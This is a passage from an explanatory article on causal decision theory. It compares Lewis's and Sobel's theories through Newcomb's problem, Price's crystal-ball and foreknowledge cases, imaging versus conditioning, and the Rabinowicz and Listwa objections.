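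The reply also depends on how the bet is worded. In a version Arif Ahmed published in 2014, the proposition concerns the laws that actually hold. Taking B when that proposition is true would require a breach of those laws, but it is not impossible. Gallow accepts that B then dominates for anyone who, like Lewis, keeps the past fixed. *Causal Decision Theory is false* uses the same payoffs for a bet on whether yesterday's state of the world would cause the agent's choice, and concludes that causal decision theory again recommends the bet corresponding to B. Gallow's reply therefore answers Hedden's case, but in Ahmed's, Lewis's theory still recommends a bet that is almost certain to lose. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* argues that causal theorists can bet sensibly on the laws if they tie certain counterfactuals more closely to facts about the actual world.

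### Evidence about how a chance process will turn out

Price finds a conflict between Lewis's theory of decision and his exception to the Principal Principle. Lewis thought it an "obvious blunder" to have credence 1/2 that the next toss will land heads if one knows that the coin is fair but will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses. In such a case, credence should follow the evidence about the results.

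In Price's example, an agent gets a free bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $100, and a correct bet on tails pays $50. A source with a crystal ball tells her, truthfully, that when she bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. Betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25 if she uses the coin's chances, but $1 and $49.50 if she uses the source's evidence.

If the agent has to bet, Lewis can say that her credence in tails is 0.99 and that she should bet on tails. Price then adds the option of not betting. The evidence now concerns only what happens if she bets, and Price argues that Lewis, who requires unconditional credences, has to use 0.5 and recommend heads. Lewis would then have three unattractive choices. Recommending heads in both games would conflict with his view of inadmissible evidence, and recommending tails in both would conflict with his decision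 theory. If he recommended tails in the first game and heads in the second, adding the option of refusing free money would reverse his choice between the bets.

This argument seems too quick, because an agent who expects to bet does not have an unconditional credence of 0.5 in tails. If her credence that she will bet is q, and the coin is 50% likely to land tails if she doesn't, her credence in tails is 0.99q + 0.5(1 − q). Tails is the better bet once this is above 2/3, which only requires q to be above about 0.34. Since the bet is free, she should be nearly certain that she will take it.

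Price's other example is harder for Lewis. Tomorrow the opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight and nothing if it lands heads. The agent can also take a visible $1,000. The crystal ball shows that the coin lands tails for 99% of one-boxers and heads for 99% of two-boxers. Her choice does not affect the chances, so there is only one probabilistic full pattern, K, on which the coin is fair whatever she does. Each act's U is therefore V(A & K). If she sets her credences by the crystal ball's evidence, V(A & K) is 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, so one-boxing has the higher U by Lewis's own formula. To get two-boxing, she would have to set her credences by the chances and ignore the crystal ball.

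Lewis thought cases of foreknowledge were more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb's problem, and said that he had "no firm views" about them. Price objects that Lewis's policy on inadmissible evidence already gives clear advice in these cases, so Lewis cannot set them aside. Price proposes understanding causal dependence in terms of the evidence available to a deliberating agent. On that view, the contents of the box depend causally on the choice, even in the original Newcomb's problem, and causal decision theory recommends one-boxing.

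Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* defends causal decision theory without redefining causation, though not Lewis's version as it stands. In one case, a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, and an oracle who sees the future reports that the coin will land tails. By the chances alone, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50), or $25, but accepting it would be foolish. Gallow's remedy is to hold fixed everything that is causally independent of the choice, including both the coin's chances and how it lands. People already do this in ordinary cases. If someone turns down a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, it seems plainly true that she would have won.

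Comparing this bet with Price's coin-filled box shows why Gallow's constraint is useful:

| How the agent values an act | Bet the oracle says will lose | Price's coin-filled box |
|---|---|---|
| By the chances | Accept (+$25) | Take both |
| By her credences given the act and a fair coin | Decline (−$50) | Take one |
| By holding the coin's result fixed | Decline (−$50) | Take both |

A causal theorist wants to decline the bet and to take both boxes, and only the last method recommends both choices. In these two cases, that method fits Lewis's main thesis if the dependency hypotheses are about how the coin will land whatever the agent does, but it doesn't fit his tentative thesis that the hypotheses give only chances.

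The method has a consequence that many people will dislike. In one example, Santa has left a child and her sister one wrapped present each, with a toy in one and a lump of coal in the other. The child has a purely decorative sticker, and an oracle tells her that the present she puts it on contains the toy. Gallow holds that she has no more reason to put it on her own present than on her sister's, because the sticker cannot change what is inside. If she had to pay to put it on her own, an onlooker who could see inside both presents would think she was wasting her money.

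## How does Sobel reach two-boxing, and where does he part from Lewis?

Sobel's rule starts from individual possible worlds and does not need a partition of factors or hypotheses. An agent using it considers each world she might be in, works out what might result if she did the act there, and divides her credence in that world among the possible results.

Sobel revised his 1978 manuscript in September 1979, but in *Circumstances and dominance in a causal decision theory* (1985) he still listed it as an unpublished working paper. Lewis had by then described the theory in print. Later authors quote the statement of it in Sobel's *Notes on decision theory* (1986). In 1989 Sobel published a paper of theorems about partitions.

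### A conditional with a chance inside it

Sobel's basic statement has the form "if A were the case, it might, with a chance of x, be that C". For example, if a fair coin that nobody has flipped were flipped, it might, with a chance of 0.5, land heads. When x is 1, the statement amounts to "if A were the case, C would be the case", and when x is 0, to "if A were the case, C would not be the case".

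Gallow puts these numbers into an imaging function. For each world W and act A, the function gives a probability distribution, Wᴬ, over worlds in which the agent does A. Wᴬ is the image of W on A, and Wᴬ(C) is the x in Sobel's conditional. The agent's credence in C imaged on A is then an average over the worlds she might be in:

Pᴬ(C) = Σ P(W) × Wᴬ(C)

The act's causal expected utility uses these imaged credences as weights on the values of worlds:

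U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(W) × V(W)

The philosopher James Joyce adopted the same rule in 1999.

Imaging differs from conditioning, the operation in Jeffrey's formula, roughly as two kinds of supposition differ. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, illustrate them with Richard Nixon and the nuclear button. Someone who supposes that he did press it in the 1970s treats this as new evidence and keeps what she knows about later history. There was no nuclear war, so she concludes that the failsafes must have worked. Someone who supposes that he had pressed it sets that later history aside and follows the effects of the act. She concludes that the Russians would have retaliated and devastation would have followed. On their account, evidential and causal decision theory share one formula and differ only in which kind of supposition supplies the weights.

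### Newcomb's problem by imaging

For the undecided agent with a 90% accurate predictor, the two operations give these credences:

| World | Credence | Conditioned on one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing | Conditioned on two-boxing | Imaged on two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One box, empty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
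| Both boxes, empty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Conditioning on one-boxing throws out the two worlds in which she takes both boxes and doubles her credence in the others. Imaging throws nothing out. If she took one box in the world where she in fact takes both and the opaque box is full, it would still be full, so that world's 0.05 moves to "one box, full". The 0.45 in "both boxes, empty" moves to "one box, empty" in the same way. Her credence in a full box stays at 0.5 whichever act she supposes:

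U(one box) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000

U(both boxes) = 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

The result depends on reading Sobel's conditional in the standard way, without back-tracking. With back-tracking images, the 0.45 probability of "both boxes, empty" would move to "one box, full", and the total for one-boxing would return to 900,000.

An image can also divide a world's credence among several worlds. Take a world where the agent declines to pay $100 for a $1 bet on a coin. The image on betting gives half of that world's credence to a world where she loses $99 and half to one where she loses $100. The bet is therefore worth −$99.50, as it is for Skyrms and Lewis.

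### Coarser partitions

Nobody can list every possible world. Sobel's partition theorems concern when an agent can work with a coarser partition and still get the same total. Gallow, following Joyce, proves a very general result of this kind. For any partition of Z's,

U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(Z) × Vᴬ(Z)

where Vᴬ(Z) is the average value of the worlds in Z, weighted by their imaged credences. If each Z also settles everything the agent cares about, Vᴬ(Z) is just the ordinary value of Z, and she needs imaging only for the weights.

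This makes Sobel's rule less sensitive than Skyrms's to how the possibilities are divided. Skyrms's rule recommended one-boxing when the possibilities were divided into "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is incorrect", because it used the unconditional credence of 0.9 in a correct prediction. Sobel's rule images that credence on each act, which lowers it to 0.5, because the prediction would be correct under one-boxing only if the box is full, and under two-boxing only if it is empty. The totals are again 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing.

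An agent can use unconditional credences as weights when imaging leaves her credence in each cell of the partition unchanged. "Full" and "empty" meet this condition, but "correct" and "incorrect" do not. Sobel therefore treats the restriction that Skyrms and Lewis place on their K's as a condition for using this shortcut.

### Must the outcome be a causal consequence?

Sobel also added a causal requirement to his conditional, which Schwarz criticises in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*. Leaving chance aside, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true on Sobel's definition if C is true and would remain true given A. It is also true if C is false but would be true as a causal consequence of A.

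Sobel's requirement looks useful in an example from Cian Dorr. Frank has devoted his life to defending a true deterministic theory of the laws of nature. He is fairly sure that he will not give $1,000 to charity. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if Frank gave the money, the laws would be slightly different, and he would have devoted his life to a mistake. On Gibbard and Harper's formula, that would count against the donation. Sobel's requirement seems to remove the problem, since the donation would not cause the theory to be false.

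But requiring outcomes to be causal consequences also excludes things that matter. Suppose Frank cares about speaking the truth for its own sake. Speaking does not cause his words to be true, so a rule that counted only causal consequences would leave this concern out when he decides what to say.

Sobel's own rule sums over worlds, which makes the requirement harder to interpret. Much of any world happened before the act, so it is odd to call the whole world a consequence of the act. If no merely possible world counts as a consequence of the act, the conditional "if A were done, W would be the case" is true only when W is actual and the agent does A in it. The weight on W is then her credence in W. Schwarz points out that if an agent is choosing between $0.50 and $1 and is 90% sure she will take the $0.50, she would value the $0.50 at $0.45 and the $1 at $0.10. In Newcomb's problem, the undecided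 agent's totals would be 450,000 for one-boxing and 50,500 for two-boxing, which are half of Jeffrey's. The rule would therefore recommend one-boxing.

Sobel cannot have meant this, but Schwarz argues that he faces a dilemma on any reading. If every world that would result from an act counts as its causal consequence, the requirement makes no difference, and without chances the theory is the same as Gibbard and Harper's. If some of those worlds do not count, and the agent gives any credence to the worlds from which they would result, the weights add up to less than 1, which pulls the act's value towards 0. For example, an agent who cares only about doing A gives value 1 to every world in which she does it and 0 to every other world. Doing A should then have a utility of 1, but it would have less.

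Schwarz suspects that Sobel mentioned the requirement only to show which reading of the ordinary conditional he had in mind, and did not see it as an addition. If so, Sobel can drop the requirement without losing anything. Gallow's version of the rule leaves it out, and the weights in that version always add up to 1 because each image is a probability distribution.

### When Sobel and Lewis agree

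Lewis's hypotheses concern what the chances would be, whereas Sobel's conditional concerns what might, with some chance, happen. Sobel thought that the difference between the two theories was not great. Gallow proves that they give every act the same value under three assumptions:

- There is always a fact about what the chances would be if the agent did each act.
- The image of a world on an act is the distribution of chances there would be if she did the act in that world.
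- Her credences, given an act and a dependency hypothesis, match the chances, which excludes inadmissible evidence.

All the worlds in a dependency hypothesis K then have the same image on A, and that image lies entirely within K. Imaging on A therefore redistributes credence within K without changing K's total, so K has the same weight, P(K), under imaging as in Lewis's formula. Within K, imaging distributes credence according to the chances, while Lewis's V(A & K) distributes it by conditioning on A and K. The two give the same proportions if the agent's credences match the chances.

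Without the last assumption, Lewis's and Sobel's rules can disagree, as they do in Price's example of the coin-filled box and crystal ball. If the agent's credences follow the crystal ball, Lewis's formula recommends one-boxing. Sobel's rule, with images equal to the chances, still recommends two-boxing, which it values at 501,000 against 500,000 for one-boxing. A causal theorist will prefer Sobel's answer, but with images set the same way, his rule would also recommend betting on heads in Gallow's example, where an oracle has said that bet will lose.

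Elstein and Williams still think counterfactual supposition should follow the chances, even for someone with an oracle. They point out that people also use such suppositions to test hypotheses. An investigator who knows that an explosion happened may want to say that it would have been unlikely if a certain chemical had been present. An exception for inadmissible evidence would prevent her from saying so. They leave open what an agent with an oracle should choose.

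### Chances that are not there

Lewis's theory needs a fact about the chances for every act in every world. Joyce doubted that there always is one. For example, he held that the actual facts do not make any figure reasonable for the chance that a child you never have would have grown up to be a dentist.

A world without such a fact belongs to none of Lewis's probabilistic full patterns. If an agent gives credence 0.4 to worlds of this kind, the patterns have a total credence of only 0.6, and Lewis's sum leaves those worlds out. Lewis knew that his approach would differ from Sobel's if he had to give up the assumption, and proposed to "cross that bridge if we come to it". Joyce thought Lewis did have to give it up, and sided with Sobel.

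An imaging function can assign a number even where there is no definite chance, but Joyce limits what that number can be. Pᴬ(C) must be at least as high as the expected chance of C if A were done, counting only worlds where there is such a chance, and no higher than 1 minus the expected chance of not-C. Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 that the extra child would have had a 0.1 chance of becoming a dentist, and credence 0.4 that there would have been no definite chance. Her imaged credence must then lie between 0.06 and 0.46. If she were sure that the chances were definite, the two limits would be equal.

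The range is wide, and a decision could depend on where in it the number falls. Gallow describes one way to choose the number. The agent takes everything that would definitely be true if she did the act, and averages the chances in the worlds where all of it is true, weighted by her own credences. Sobel's framework allows such a proposal, which is an advantage over Lewis's, but it does not itself supply the number.

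### When an act and a hypothesis have zero credence together

Lewis's formula also fails if the agent has credence 0 in A & K. V(A & K) is then undefined, because she cannot condition on something she is certain is false. Lewis admitted that his rule "falls silent" here, but he replied that a rational agent is never in this position: "Nothing should ever be held as certain as all that". However strong her reasons for thinking that she will not do A if K is true, she should keep some tiny credence in A & K, which is enough to define V(A & K).

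The bet on whether the laws and the initial state entail one's own choice challenges this reply. On Lewis's view of counterfactuals, the hypothesis on which bet A would win $1 seems to be true only if the agent takes A, so she seems bound to give credence 0 to taking B while that hypothesis is true. Gallow describes a world where she takes B and the hypothesis is true. It contains nothing but trillions of duplicates of the agent facing the same decision, and all of them take A except her. For Lewis, laws are the regularities in the best overall summary of what happens. If she had taken A too, "everyone who faces this decision takes A" would have been a law, and A would have won.

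A tiny credence in this world makes Lewis's formula defined. But V(B & K) averages only over worlds where B and K are both true, so if the duplicate worlds are the only such worlds, they alone determine its value, however improbable they are. An agent who would hate to live in a universe of duplicates would therefore have to value bet B less, even though she is nearly certain that she does not live in one.

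Sobel's rule has no such gap. For worlds where she takes A, the image on A is a world in which she wins $1. For worlds where she takes B, the image on A is a world in which she loses $10. Every image on B is a world in which she loses $1. Sobel's rule therefore gives the same totals that Gallow obtains for Lewis, but without the duplicates.

### Rabinowicz's comparison and the Faulty Signal Problem

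Lewis had thought Sobel's theory equivalent to his own. In 1982 Wlodek Rabinowicz compared the two and found that Sobel's applied to more decision problems. He also showed that three assumptions are inconsistent:

- Every available act is compatible with every dependency hypothesis.
- The image of a world on an act sometimes divides its credence among several worlds.
- If the agent does A in a world, the image of that world on A is the world itself. (This is called centering.)

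The $1 coin bet shows why. In a world where the agent declines, the image on betting is half heads and half tails. Let K be the hypothesis that betting has this divided image. If K is compatible with betting, then in some world she bets and K is true, so the image of that world on betting is divided. But centering requires the image to be that world alone, in which the coin lands a particular way.

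Someone who keeps centering must therefore accept that betting and K are incompatible. Lewis's advice to keep a tiny credence in their conjunction then doesn't help, because there is no world to assign it to, so his rule yields no recommendation about an ordinary bet on a coin. Sobel's rule still applies. The worlds in which she bets contribute their actual results, the others contribute an even mixture, and the total is −$99.50.

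Lewis replied that he rejected centering for images. A coin that lands heads still had a 0.5 chance of landing tails, so the image should be divided between the two outcomes even in a world where she bets. He accepted centering only for "would" counterfactuals, meaning that where A and C are both true, so is "if A were done, C would be the case". Sobel cannot so easily accept one kind of centering and reject the other, because on his reading a "would" counterfactual is true only if the image gives its consequent a probability of 1.

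Lewis did concede a smaller point to Rabinowicz. He had identified his dependency hypotheses with the groups of worlds that have the same images on every act. Rabinowicz observed that these groups specify how everything depends on the act, whereas Lewis's hypotheses specify only how the things the agent cares about depend on it. Lewis answered that he could have used the fuller hypotheses throughout.

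Listwa's *The Faulty Signal Problem* (2018) presents a new counterexample and argues that Lewis's theory gives no recommendation in it. The paper places the case in a class of problems with "counterfactual asymmetries", which is wider than the class Rabinowicz identified. The bet on one's own choice seems to have such an asymmetry. In a world where the agent takes A and wins $1, she would have lost $1 if she had taken B. But in the world where she takes B and loses $1, she would have lost $10, not won $1, if she had taken A.

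Listwa then argues that the gap comes from a mistaken picture of deliberation. Because Lewis conditions on the act, he treats the agent as someone who produces evidence, as evidential decision theory does. Sobel instead uses imaging, in which the agent supposes that she performs the act while respecting her own views about what causes what. Listwa concludes that a genuinely causal theory needs imaging.

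The counterexample does not support so strong a conclusion. A rule that gives no verdict in some cases need not be evidential in the others, and Lewis weights the K's by their unconditional probabilities, which already excludes the act's value as news about which K is true. Price's coin-filled box supports Listwa better, because there the evidence enters through V(A & K), within a single dependency hypothesis.

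### Centered chances

In *Letters from Long Ago*, an essay in a volume honouring Sobel, Rabinowicz (2009) proposed keeping centering and changing the chances. An act's utility in a world is an average of the values of its possible outcomes. Its expected utility is the average of those utilities, weighted by the agent's credences in the worlds. Ordinary chances depend only on what happens up to the choice, but Rabinowicz's centered chances also depend on what happens afterwards.

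Suppose a medical treatment has a 0.99 chance of a result worth 100 and a 0.01 chance of one worth −1,000. A patient takes it, and the bad result occurs. The treatment's utility in that world is 89 if we use ordinary chances (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000). It is −1,000 if we use centered chances, because the bad result actually happened and so has a centered chance of 1.

This rarely changes what the agent should do. Before she decides, she expects the treatment to succeed in 99% of the worlds where she takes it, so the centered utilities in those worlds also average 89. Rabinowicz accepts that the recommendations differ only in rather peculiar cases.

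Foreknowledge may provide some of them. If the oracle is right that the coin will land tails, the bet on heads has a centered utility of −$50 in every world where the agent takes it. Suppose the centered chance of tails is also 1 in worlds where she declines and the coin lands tails anyway. The bet's expected utility is then −$50, and she should refuse it. The same treatment of the coin in Price's example would keep the contents of the box fixed and recommend taking both boxes. A causal theorist wants both answers, but they depend on how centered chances work in worlds where the agent does something else, and Rabinowicz concedes that a precise definition is hard to give.
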